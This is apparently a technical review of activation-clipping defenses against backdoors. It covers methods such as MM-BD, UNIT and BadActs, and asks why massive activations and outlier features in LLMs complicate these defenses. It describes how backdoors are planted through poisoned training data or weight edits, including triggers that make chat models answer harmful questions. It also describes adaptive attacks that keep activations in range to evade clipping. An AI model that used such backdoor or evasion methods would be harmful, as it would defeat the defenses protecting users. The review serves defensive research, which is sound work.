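# Massive activations and outlier features in language models as obstacles to clipping defenses against backdoors

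## Background on hidden states, backdoors and clipping

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test and still misbehave when the attacker supplies the trigger. One proposed defense is clipping, in which the defender measures how large the model's internal numbers get on harmless text, then caps anything larger while the model runs. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Researchers developed clipping on image classifiers and later tried it on small text classifiers. It is harder to use on large language models because they produce a few enormous internal numbers even on harmless text, and some models stop working without them.

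### How a transformer passes numbers along

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Almost all current text generators are decoder-only transformers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a stack of layers, each with an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward network (or MLP) that transforms the result. The model generates a passage by adding each predicted token to the input and running again.

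Each layer outputs a hidden state, a grid of numbers with one row per token position and one column per feature dimension. An activation is a single number in this grid, as in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, a short sentence produces a grid of roughly 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of about 0.2. Most columns have no meaning that a person could name, but the next layer applies the same weights to a given column, such as column 1415, whatever the text. A defender can therefore hope to learn a typical range for each column.

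A layer adds to the hidden state it receives and does not overwrite it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the grid that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer computes, the output is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The first term on the right is the residual connection. Suppose an early layer puts 2,000 into one cell and the following layers each add one or two. The cell stays near 2,000 until a later layer adds a large negative number. An edit also persists, so a defender who caps a cell after layer 5 changes the input to every layer from 6 onward.

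Values of that size would upset the arithmetic inside a layer if they went in raw. Modern models therefore normalize each row before the attention block and again before the feed-forward network. Many use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper alternative to the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the row's mean and divides by its standard deviation; RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With the small constant $\epsilon$ that *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, includes in its definition, the formula for a row $x$ of $d$ numbers is

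$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}\; g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is a gain that the model learns for column $i$. The constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Doubling every number in the row leaves the result practically unchanged.

Changing one number in the row changes the normalized values of all the others. Take a toy row of four activations, 3, −1, 2 and 400, with all gains set to 1. Its root mean square is about 200, so the normalized row is 0.015, −0.005, 0.010 and 2.0. If a defender caps the 400 at 5, the root mean square falls to about 3.1 and the normalized row becomes 0.96, −0.32, 0.64 and 1.60. The other three activations are now about 64 times larger when they enter the next block. Normalization applies only to the copy of the hidden state that enters a block. The residual connection carries the unnormalized values forward, so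 a hidden state can contain huge values even in a model with many normalization layers.

Attention comes next. From each normalized row the model computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on and uses the resulting scores to average their values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write this as

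$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 6 and 0 give the first token more than 99% of the weight. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so a token can draw only on itself and on what came before. Each layer runs many such computations side by side, in units called heads.

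The attention weights in a head add up to one, so the full weight must be distributed among the tokens even when no earlier token is relevant to the current one. Because every later token can use the first token's key and value, capping an activation in the first row can shift attention throughout the text.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data or by editing the model's weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle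 brackets, according to a summary by Anthropic, which took part in the work. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. A poisoned 13-billion-parameter model continues the opening of a research paper fluently, but if the trigger is added to the end of that opening, it produces a jumble of words and symbols from several languages.

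To put a number on gibberish, the researchers used perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gives token $t_i$ the probability $p(t_i)$ in its context,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i)\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues generated text from 300 held-out prompts with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and in the fully trained models with at least 250 poisoned documents the rise was above 200. Experimenters also measure perplexity on clean human-written text after altering a model's activations. In that test, a rise is a bad result because it means the alteration damaged the model.

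Other backdoors can be measured by counting outputs. Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate is then the share of triggered generations that switch, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered generations that do not. In a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that receive the right one. The two meanings of clean accuracy are easy to confuse. A text generator could have 100% clean accuracy in the first sense and still have lost much of its ability to reason or write, so a fair test of a defense on a generator also needs perplexity on clean text or scores on general benchmarks.

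Scoring open-ended output also requires a judge. Li and colleagues planted backdoors that make chat models answer harmful questions they would otherwise refuse, and used a separate language model to decide whether each reply answered the question. In one backdoored version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 35 of 50 test questions when the trigger was at the start of the prompt and on 28 of 50 when it was at the end. A working backdoor can therefore fail on many prompts even without a defense, and a defender should measure improvement from that baseline rather than from 100%.

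### Clipping, zeroing and mean replacement

Clipping replaces any value beyond a bound with the bound itself. With a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$,

$$\mathrm{clip}(x) = \max(a, \min(x, b)).$$

Some defenses use only the upper bound. This is enough for networks whose units pass through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Activations in a transformer's hidden state can be positive or negative, and a large negative value can matter as much as a large positive one, so clipping them generally requires both bounds.

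Experiments on large activations often use two other operations, zeroing and mean replacement. Zeroing sets chosen activations to zero, and mean replacement sets them to their average value at the same place on clean text. For example, suppose an activation stays between −3 and 5 on clean text, with an average of 1.5, and an input raises it to 12. Clipping to the clean range gives 5, zeroing gives 0 and mean replacement gives 1.5. If the next input produces a 4, clipping leaves it unchanged, but zeroing still changes it to 0 and mean replacement to 1.5.

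These operations have very different effects when an activation's clean average is large. Sun and colleagues measured one activation in LLaMA2-7B that averages about 2,557 over 100 clean sequences. If it is 2,600 on some input, mean replacement changes it by less than 2%, while zeroing sets it to 0. Clipping leaves it unchanged with a bound of 3,000 and reduces it to 5 with a bound of 5, which is very close to zeroing. An experiment that zeroes an activation is therefore indirect evidence about clipping, and this evidence is stronger for tight bounds than for loose ones.

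### The case for clipping in three premises

The argument that clipping should disable a backdoor rests on three premises.

1. A trigger pushes some activations above the range they take on clean inputs.
2. A small clean sample is enough to reveal that range.
3. The defender can cut values beyond a useful bound without harming the model's normal behavior.

Together, these premises would give a defense that needs no examples of the trigger and no retraining. A bound higher than any activation the model produces has no effect, so the "useful" bound in the third premise must fall below at least some of the activations that the trigger drives up.

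All three premises come from work on classifiers. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) treats a backdoor as a form of overfitting in which the trigger uses abnormally large activations to outweigh everything in an image that points to its true class. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also reports much higher activations on triggered images in the units responsible for the backdoor, and it estimates the clean range from 5% or less of the training data. The claim that a defender can bound every unit without reducing clean accuracy goes back at least to *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022). For text, *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case using BERT, a small language model, trained as a classifier, but it looks for activations that drift out of range in either direction.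 It lists the method's reliance on a clean sample among its limitations.

Natural outliers, the very large activations that a model produces on clean inputs, put the second and third premises in doubt. A clean sample that contains them yields a very wide range. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token alone can stretch the range of a column into the thousands, while the typical activation in the grid is a fraction of one. A small sample may also miss some outliers, because in certain models they occur only at particular words or punctuation marks. Cutting outliers can also do harm. Sun and colleagues found that setting four activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero ruined the model's predictions, whereas setting the same four to their mean values changed almost nothing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) offers the explanation that, through normalization, such activations function as implicit parameters,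 fixed quantities that the model depends on much as it depends on its weights. A bound low enough to clip a moderately raised activation could also reduce these outliers to a small fraction of their normal size.

Whether a trigger raises activations is a separate question from whether a model has natural outliers. It needs its own evidence in generative models, because their backdoors have to steer a whole sequence of tokens, while a classifier's backdoor only has to force one label. Li and colleagues compared hidden states in backdoored chat models and found that harmful prompts with a trigger looked similar to harmless ones. They used clustering and average cosine similarity, which describe a layer as a whole and give little evidence about whether a few individual activations had left their clean range.

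## How clipping defenses set their bounds and what they assume

A clipping defense sets an upper bound on the activation of every unit in a network. The highest value seen on clean inputs may be too high a bound, because a trigger may raise a unit only to a level that some rare clean input also reaches. The published methods therefore start with loose bounds and lower them while checking that the model still handles clean inputs. They differ mainly in the criterion they use to lower the bounds and in how they measure the harm to performance on clean inputs.

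### The smallest bounds that preserve clean behavior

In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues were mostly concerned with detecting whether an image classifier has a backdoor, and they added a clipping step to repair one that does. Their networks use ReLUs, so each layer $l$ needs only a list of upper bounds $z_l$, one per unit. The weights don't change. The task is then to find the smallest bounds with which the classifier still labels at least 95% of a small clean set correctly. A count of correct labels gives gradient descent nothing smooth to follow, so in practice the algorithm minimizes

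$$L(Z) = \frac{1}{|D|\,|Y|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c\in Y}\big[\bar g_c(x;Z)-g_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda\sum_{l}\lVert z_l\rVert_2 .$$

$D$ is the clean set, $Y$ is the set of classes and $Z$ denotes all the bounds. The logit $g_c(x)$ is the original network's score for class $c$ before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\bar g_c$ is the clipped network's logit. The squared differences penalize changes in the logits on clean images, while the norms $\lVert z_l\rVert_2$ penalize large bounds. The algorithm starts with bounds so high that they clip nothing, lowers them by gradient descent and adjusts $\lambda$ to keep accuracy above the limit.

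These networks scan an image with small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid with one activation per location. Wang and colleagues set a single bound for each map, reasoning that a filter's activations should have the same range across the image.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with five kinds of trigger. With 20 clean images per class, the average attack success rate fell from above 90% to between 1.8% and 12.2% for four of the triggers, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.4 points. The fifth trigger, a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, still succeeded more than 99% of the time, and more than half the time with 500 clean images per class. It raises internal activations only slightly above those of clean images, so the bounds clipped little. The assumption that a trigger pushes activations out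 of their clean range can therefore fail even in image classification, where clipping began.

### Limiting the margin

A backdoored classifier tends to be unusually confident in the attacker's class. Researchers measure this confidence by the margin, the gap between a class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. *MM-BD* used abnormal margins to detect backdoors, but its original clipping loss ignored margins and penalized the size of the bounds. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) find this omission somewhat surprising in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*.

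The revised method, which Wang and colleagues describe in *Improved Activation Clipping*, keeps the squared differences and replaces the norms with a penalty on margins:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{c\in Y}\frac{1}{J_c}\sum_{j=1}^{J_c}\;\max_{x_{jc}}\Big[\bar f_c(x_{jc};Z)-\max_{k\neq c}\bar f_k(x_{jc};Z)\Big].$$

The functions $\bar f_c$ are the clipped network's logits, and $J_c$ is the number of searches for class $c$. Training alternates between two steps. The first step keeps the bounds fixed and changes the pixels of random images by gradient ascent until it finds images that the network assigns to each class with extreme confidence. The second step keeps those images fixed and adjusts the bounds to shrink the margins while preserving the logits of clean images. The defender doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose, because the search covers all of them. This method takes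 about 274 seconds per network, compared with 25 for the older method.

On the chessboard trigger, with 50 clean images per class, the average attack success rate was 82% under the older method and 26% under the revised one. The revised method's rate had a standard deviation of 36 points, so its result depended heavily on which network was being defended. Both methods did well on the other triggers.

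The researchers got better results by running the original and clipped networks side by side. They flagged any input whose margin shrank abnormally under clipping, and the chessboard trigger's success rate fell below 1%. Clipping here serves mainly to detect suspicious inputs, so the clipped network doesn't have to give the right answer by itself.

Wang and colleagues also tested clipping with both lower and upper bounds, which a transformer's hidden state would need. They replaced the ReLUs in one network with LeakyReLUs, which let negative values through at a tenth of their size. The trigger then produced activations with large absolute values, some of them negative. Clipping on both sides reduced attack success from 99.98% to 4.77%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 87.16%.

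### A separate bound for each neuron

A simpler method sets every unit's bound by the same rule, such as the mean clean activation plus three standard deviations. Before proposing UNIT, Cheng and colleagues tested this method on an attack whose trigger is a sunshine effect applied to the whole image. With bounds at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, clean accuracy was about 90%, but the attack still succeeded 20% of the time. With bounds at 1.5 standard deviations, attack success fell to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. UNIT reached the same 4% attack success with 91.6% clean accuracy.

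Their explanation is that neurons contribute to a backdoor to very different degrees. Some serve only the backdoor, some serve only ordinary recognition, and others serve both. Setting every neuron's bound at the same percentile is too loose for the first group and too strict for the second. Pruning a neuron that serves both damages clean accuracy, while keeping it preserves part of the backdoor. A bound can limit only its highest activations and leave its ordinary range intact.

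UNIT clips in the same way as *MM-BD*, replacing the activation $F_k^l(x)$ of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ with $\min(F_k^l(x), \sigma_k^l)$. It learns the bounds $\sigma$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(M_\sigma(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \alpha\,\lVert\sigma\rVert_1 ,$$

where $M_\sigma$ is the clipped model, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a clean image and its label, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The norm $\lVert\sigma\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of all the bounds. Each step then updates the bounds and the weight $\alpha$:

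$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma - \eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\sigma}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \begin{cases}\alpha/2 & \text{if } P_0-P' > \epsilon,\\ 2\alpha & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$P_0$ is the original model's accuracy on held-out clean images, $P'$ is the accuracy with the current bounds, and $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in accuracy the defender will tolerate, by default 2 percentage points. Suppose the original accuracy is 95%. If a step brings it to 94%, the drop is within $\epsilon$, so $\alpha$ doubles and the next step tightens the bounds more. If accuracy later falls to 92%, the drop exceeds $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ halves. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds for which the drop stayed within $\epsilon$.

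A bound affects the cross-entropy only if some clean image produces an activation that reaches it. Until then, the penalty alone steadily lowers the bound. Once the bound cuts activations that the model needs to give the right label, further tightening raises the cross-entropy, which counteracts the penalty. Neurons that clean images seldom activate can therefore end up with lower bounds than neurons the classifier relies on.

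By default, the defender has 5% of the clean training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and uses 2,000 of them to train the bounds and 500 to measure accuracy. Each bound starts at the neuron's mean activation plus four standard deviations. About 50 training steps are enough and take about 20 seconds. Averaged over 14 attacks, clipping reduced attack success from 98.39% to 3.20% and clean accuracy from 94.26% to 91.77%. Models without a backdoor lost between 0.3 and 2.8 points of accuracy, so a defender who isn't sure whether a model has one can clip it anyway with little loss of accuracy.

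The image experiment closest to a language model used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches much as a language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Bounding each attention layer reduced attack success from 100% to 5.78% and lowered accuracy by 3.23 points. But the test involved only one simple trigger and ten labels, and it is unclear from the description whether the bounds applied to the attention block's own output or to the hidden state that the residual connection carries forward.

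### How much clean data the bounds need

When Cheng and colleagues repeated the main experiment with only 50 clean images, 0.1% of the training set, UNIT still reduced average attack success to 8.41%, although clean accuracy dropped to 87.57%. It did much worse against one attack, which trains the model to produce similar activations for triggered and clean images. That attack succeeded 59% of the time, up from 15% with the usual amount of clean data. The small sample was adequate only when clean and triggered activations were far apart.

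A defender may have no trusted data. For this case, *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) picks likely clean images from the poisoned training set, choosing those in each class on which the model has the lowest loss. It then learns bounds with essentially the same loss function as *MM-BD*. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned, clipping alone left attack success rates of 20% to 28% on three attacks. *MM-BD* left 20% to 29% when run for the same paper, so the selected images were about as useful as the clean set that the older method assumes.

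These rates are far above those in the original *MM-BD* experiments. Xu and colleagues brought them down to between 6.6% and 8.9% only by also retraining the network's last layer. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, clipping alone kept attack success below 1%, but accuracy fell by five to nine points. How well clipping works evidently varies widely with the training setup, even for the same kind of trigger.

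### Attackers who keep activations in range

An attacker who knows about clipping can try to produce a backdoor without unusual activations. Cheng and colleagues simulated this by adding a training penalty for any difference between an image's activations with and without the trigger. At the strongest setting, the penalty reduced the measured difference by a factor of about 70, but UNIT still held attack success to about 1%. According to Cheng and colleagues, the triggered activations remained slightly higher than the clean ones, so tight bounds could still cut the difference.

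Wang and colleagues tested the margin-based method against a stronger attacker, who learns the defender's bounds, trains the backdoor to work in the clipped network, penalizes triggered activations that exceed the bounds, and repeats the cycle as the bounds change. Attack success under clipping was 2.5% at the weakest penalty and 53% at the strongest, but at the strongest the model's accuracy before any defense had fallen from 90% to 78%, which might make a user suspicious. Both teams used small image classifiers and the same simple patch trigger. A larger model has more spare capacity, and these experiments don't measure how much accuracy an attacker would lose by evading clipping there.

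### From images to text classifiers

Yi and colleagues extended the approach from images to text with BadActs. Earlier text defenses often removed suspicious words, which does little against a trigger that is a writing style or sentence structure. BadActs instead learns an interval for each neuron's activation inside BERT and clips the activation at both ends. As in the image methods, it optimizes the intervals on clean examples, making them as narrow as possible while preserving the classifier's normal behavior.

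BadActs also has a detector that decides which inputs to clip. It estimates each neuron's mean and standard deviation from clean text, then counts the neurons whose activations on a new input lie more than three standard deviations from their means. If activations followed a bell curve, about 0.27% of clean values would fall outside that range, or some 25 per input in a network with 9,216 neurons. The detector therefore marks an input as suspect only if its count is unusually high.

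Averaged over 16 settings, BadActs had a clean accuracy of 93.10%, compared with 94.28% for unattacked models, and an attack success rate of 23.90%, which is much higher than in the best results on images. With the detector off, so that every input went through the intervals, clean accuracy was 90.71% and attack success 22.31%. The intervals alone thus lowered accuracy by about three and a half points, and the detector recovered most of that by letting ordinary inputs pass unchanged. On SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences labeled positive or negative, about half of the inputs with a syntactic trigger still received the attacker's label.

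Yi and colleagues also trained an attack to keep its activations near normal and found that the intervals still offered protection. They tested this only on SST-2 and with the detector off, so the result provides no evidence about the detector. The detector is probably more vulnerable than the intervals, because this kind of attack directly lowers the number of neurons outside their normal range.

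The BadActs paper doesn't specify which token positions' activations it bounds. It counts $L \times d$ neurons for a model with $L$ layers of width $d$, and gives each neuron one value per input. BERT-base has 12 layers of width 768, hence the figure of 9,216 neurons. A 20-token sentence produces 20 activation vectors at every layer, so one value per neuron suggests that BadActs uses only one vector from each layer. This is most likely the vector for the special token at the start of the input, which BERT classifiers usually predict the label from. If so, the method leaves the activations at every other position unbounded.

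BadActs did worse in a later test by Hu, Ding and colleagues, reported in *DUP*, a 2026 paper on a competing defense. With BERT on SST-2, against four triggers, clean accuracy ranged from 71% to 82% and attack success from 38% to 54%. SST-2 seems to be a hard case for BadActs, so comparing these results with the 16-setting average would exaggerate the disagreement, but the loss of clean accuracy is much larger than Yi and colleagues reported.

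Hu and colleagues also applied the three-sigma detector, without clipping, to two decoder-only language models they had trained as classifiers. With a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% to 6% of clean inputs, the detector missed the following shares of triggered inputs on SST-2.

| Trigger | BERT | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.3% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.0% | 86.8% | 7.0% |
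| Biblical style | 60.2% | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| Sentence structure | 91.7% | 78.2% | 85.6% |

Counting abnormal neurons detected the rare-word trigger almost perfectly in BERT but mostly missed it in the larger models. Even so, when a triggered input and a clean input to Qwen were paired at random, the triggered one had more abnormal neurons about 94% of the time. Both results are possible because roughly 5% of clean inputs had more abnormal neurons than most triggered inputs did. These results concern counting rather than clipping, but they show that a statistic that works on BERT can behave quite differently in a decoder-only model, even on the same task.

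### What the methods assume

All of these methods rely on a class label. UNIT trains on correct labels and stops when accuracy has dropped by a set amount. The margin-based method searches for inputs that make one class score higher than all the others. In a text generator, the nearest equivalent of a class is the next token, and a defender could replace accuracy with perplexity on clean text. It is less clear what rise in perplexity would correspond to the 2-point drop in accuracy that UNIT allows, because small errors can accumulate as the model reads its own output.

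The search for large margins would also take far more computation in a language model. At 50 searches per class, CIFAR-10 needs 500 per round, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need 1.6 million. The search adjusts pixels continuously, which has no direct equivalent for words. *MM-BD* acknowledges that its gradient-based detector may do poorly on such inputs and suggests using genetic algorithms instead. A large margin is also not suspicious in itself for a text generator, since ordinary text has many places where only one next token makes sense.

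The methods also need a fixed set of neurons, each with a range that applies to every input. Image classifiers have a fixed set because they receive images of one size, and BadActs appears to get one by reducing each text to one row per layer. But a generator's hidden state gains a row with every token. The defender could learn one bound per column and apply it at all positions, much as *MM-BD* applies one bound to a whole feature map. That would assume that a unit in a text model also has the same range at every location, which the very large activations at the first token of LLaMA2-7B contradict. Separate bounds for each position would avoid this problem but require far more clean data, and the BadActs detector would need a new rule for whether to judge the prompt once or every new token.

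Finally, these defenses assume that a small sample captures the range of clean activations. For a classifier of film reviews, a few hundred reviews may come close. But a general-purpose model also has to handle program code, tables and dozens of languages, so a defender who samples only English prose could clip activations that the model needs for other clean text. It is also unclear whether any such bound could accommodate natural outliers and still work.

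As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extension of these learned bounds to models that generate text. Hu and colleagues describe BadActs as implemented only for BERT, and give no clipping results for LLaMA or Qwen. Recent defenses for generative models use other methods. Li and colleagues argue that older defenses transfer poorly to decoder-only models because triggers work differently in classification and generation, and they prune neurons instead. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, look for directions in the model's activations and steer generation along them to prevent the unwanted output. Steering shifts many activations together, so its success wouldn't show that capping each activation works.

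## The kinds of large activation found in clean language models

On ordinary text, a large language model can produce three kinds of unusually large values. A massive activation is a single extremely large value in the hidden state, at one token and one dimension. An outlier feature is a dimension of the hidden state with high values at many tokens. A feed-forward spike is an intermediate value that exists only while a layer computes its output. Terminology varies, and Qiu's *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk abstract from Alibaba's Qwen team, calls fixed dimensions with persistently large values "residual sinks". The distinctions matter for clipping because the natural outliers that a bound affects depend on whether it applies to a single value, a whole dimension or an intermediate result.

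### Massive activations

The usual criterion comes from Sun and colleagues, who call it loose. An activation $h_{t,i}$, at token $t$ and column $i$ of a hidden state $h$, is massive if

$$|h_{t,i}| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad |h_{t,i}| \gtrsim 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|h|),$$

where the median is over all cells of that hidden state. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. The largest was therefore about 13,000 times the median. The fifth was 157, or roughly 785 times the median, which is a borderline case under a rule that says "around 1,000". Sun and colleagues count at most four massive activations in this model. The tenth-largest magnitude was only 46, and 99% of the cells were below about 1.1.

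In some models, these cells have much larger magnitudes than the rest. The second-largest magnitude in LLaMA2-13B was 781 and the third was 51, so any threshold between those two numbers selects the same two cells. In Mixtral-8x7B, the magnitudes decline more gradually. The five largest were 7,100, 5,296, 1,015, 468 and 303, the tenth was 183 and the hundredth was 91. The median was 0.3, which puts the criterion's threshold at about 300, and a cell slightly above it may differ little from one slightly below.

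Massive activations stay in the same few columns whatever the text. They occur in columns 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 of LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 of Mixtral. Mistral-7B also has them in column 2070, which led Sun and colleagues to suggest that Mistral built Mixtral from the smaller model.

Their values are also nearly constant. Over 100 sequences, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-13B had means and standard deviations of −1,277.5 ± 14.6 and −787.8 ± 8.0. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest were about 2,557 ± 141.0 and −1,507.0 ± 83.0. The standard deviation of the largest activation was thus about 1% of its mean in the 13B model and 5.5% in the 7B model. But 141 is hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, so a change of 100 that would be ordinary for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B would be extreme for almost any other.

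In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar stability in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Once the massive activations had appeared, the first token's row kept nearly the same length and direction across inputs from different tasks and through the middle layers. Qwen3-4B doesn't add a BOS token, the special token that some models place at the start of every sequence, so the similarity can't come from a fixed first token.

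### Where massive activations appear

In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, massive activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, remain almost unchanged until layer 30, and then shrink. They first appear at layer 4 of 40 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports the same rise, plateau and fall in three Llama and four Qwen models. During the plateau, each attention or feed-forward block typically adds a hundredth to a thousandth of a massive activation's existing value.

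In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) measured the additions of opposite sign that shrink massive activations in the last layers. In LLaMA2-13B, an early layer adds −1,211 to dimension 4743 of the first token's hidden state, and the last two layers add 415 and 824, leaving about 28. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the last layer adds 299.75 to an entry that received −300.5 near the start of the network. A defender who examined only the final hidden state could therefore miss activations present through most of the network.

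The positions of massive activations within a text vary more between models. Sun and colleagues sort models into three classes:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| The first token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| The first token and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| The first token, delimiters such as periods and commas, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

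Almost any token produces massive activations at the first position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports a test of every token in a model's vocabulary at that position. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the 32,000 tokens produced massive activations, compared with 98.40% in Qwen2.5 7B and 99.93% in Qwen3 8B. The exceptions, which number about 2,500 in Qwen2.5 7B, were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. A text that begins with one of them may have a very different first row of activations from the clean sample.

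The three classes don't cover every model. A wider survey, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), found massive activations on content words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two versions of Google's Gemma 3. A defender working with such a model can't assume that all its natural outliers are on the first token, punctuation or function words.

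### Outlier features

The standard definition of an outlier feature is older and comes from work on quantization, the practice of storing numbers with fewer bits. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that when large models run with 8-bit arithmetic, a few columns with large values leave too little precision for all the other values. They call a column an outlier feature if it contains magnitudes of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions.

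All three thresholds are practical choices. The researchers chose a magnitude of 6 because 8-bit arithmetic no longer reduced accuracy once they kept every column containing a value at least that large in 16-bit form. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have just one outlier feature. A column that narrowly fails the definition may therefore not differ in kind from one that meets it.

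Outlier features involve far more values than massive activations, which often number fewer than ten among tens of millions of activations. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values for a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six columns. These columns had large values in every layer and at about 75% of the token positions. Almost every outlier feature was either entirely positive or entirely negative, so a single upper or lower bound would usually be enough to cap it.

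Sun and colleagues applied this definition to LLaMA2 and required a column to meet it on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these columns had massive activations. For long texts, this can be explained by how few positions have massive activations. If column 1415 is very large at two of 4,096 tokens, it is large at 0.05% of positions, far below the required 6%.

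The two literatures also tend to measure activations at different points in the model. Sun and colleagues define massive activations in the hidden state passed between layers, while Dettmers and colleagues looked at the inputs to the weight matrices inside a layer, most of which have already been normalized. Normalization can create outlier columns. Raman and colleagues found that the first ones appeared in the normalized copy of the hidden state that enters the first attention block, largely because of the model's learned gains for those columns. A defense that clips the hidden state between layers might therefore miss some of the outlier features that quantization researchers report.

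Raman and colleagues also use a stricter definition. They call a column a "channel-wise outlier" if its mean is more than four standard deviations above the mean of the whole grid and its own standard deviation is below one third, so its values must be consistently high. Under the older definition, a column can qualify by reaching 6 at about one token in seventeen, even if it is near zero at the others. Counts from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

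### Spikes inside feed-forward blocks

Massive activations in the hidden state usually begin as a spike inside a feed-forward block. Many current models use a gated block, which computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

Here $x$ is a normalized row, and $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ turn it into two longer lists. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists cell by cell. The down-projection, $W_{\text{down}}$, then converts the product back to the width of the hidden state.

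Raman and colleagues recorded the largest values at each step in the second layer of LLaMA3.2-3B. Before the layer multiplied two lists of values together, one list reached 13.67 and the other −36.5. The product contained a spike of −499.25, and its next-largest magnitude was 37. The down-projection turned this spike into activations with magnitudes of 328 and 303 in two columns of the block's output. The spike itself disappears when the layer finishes, since the residual connection carries forward only the block's output.

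In GPT-2, which has an older, ungated block, the spike appears immediately after the activation function, the nonlinear step between the block's two weight matrices. In gated models, spikes occur mainly in early and late layers and at only a few tokens, according to Owen and colleagues' summary of earlier quantization work.

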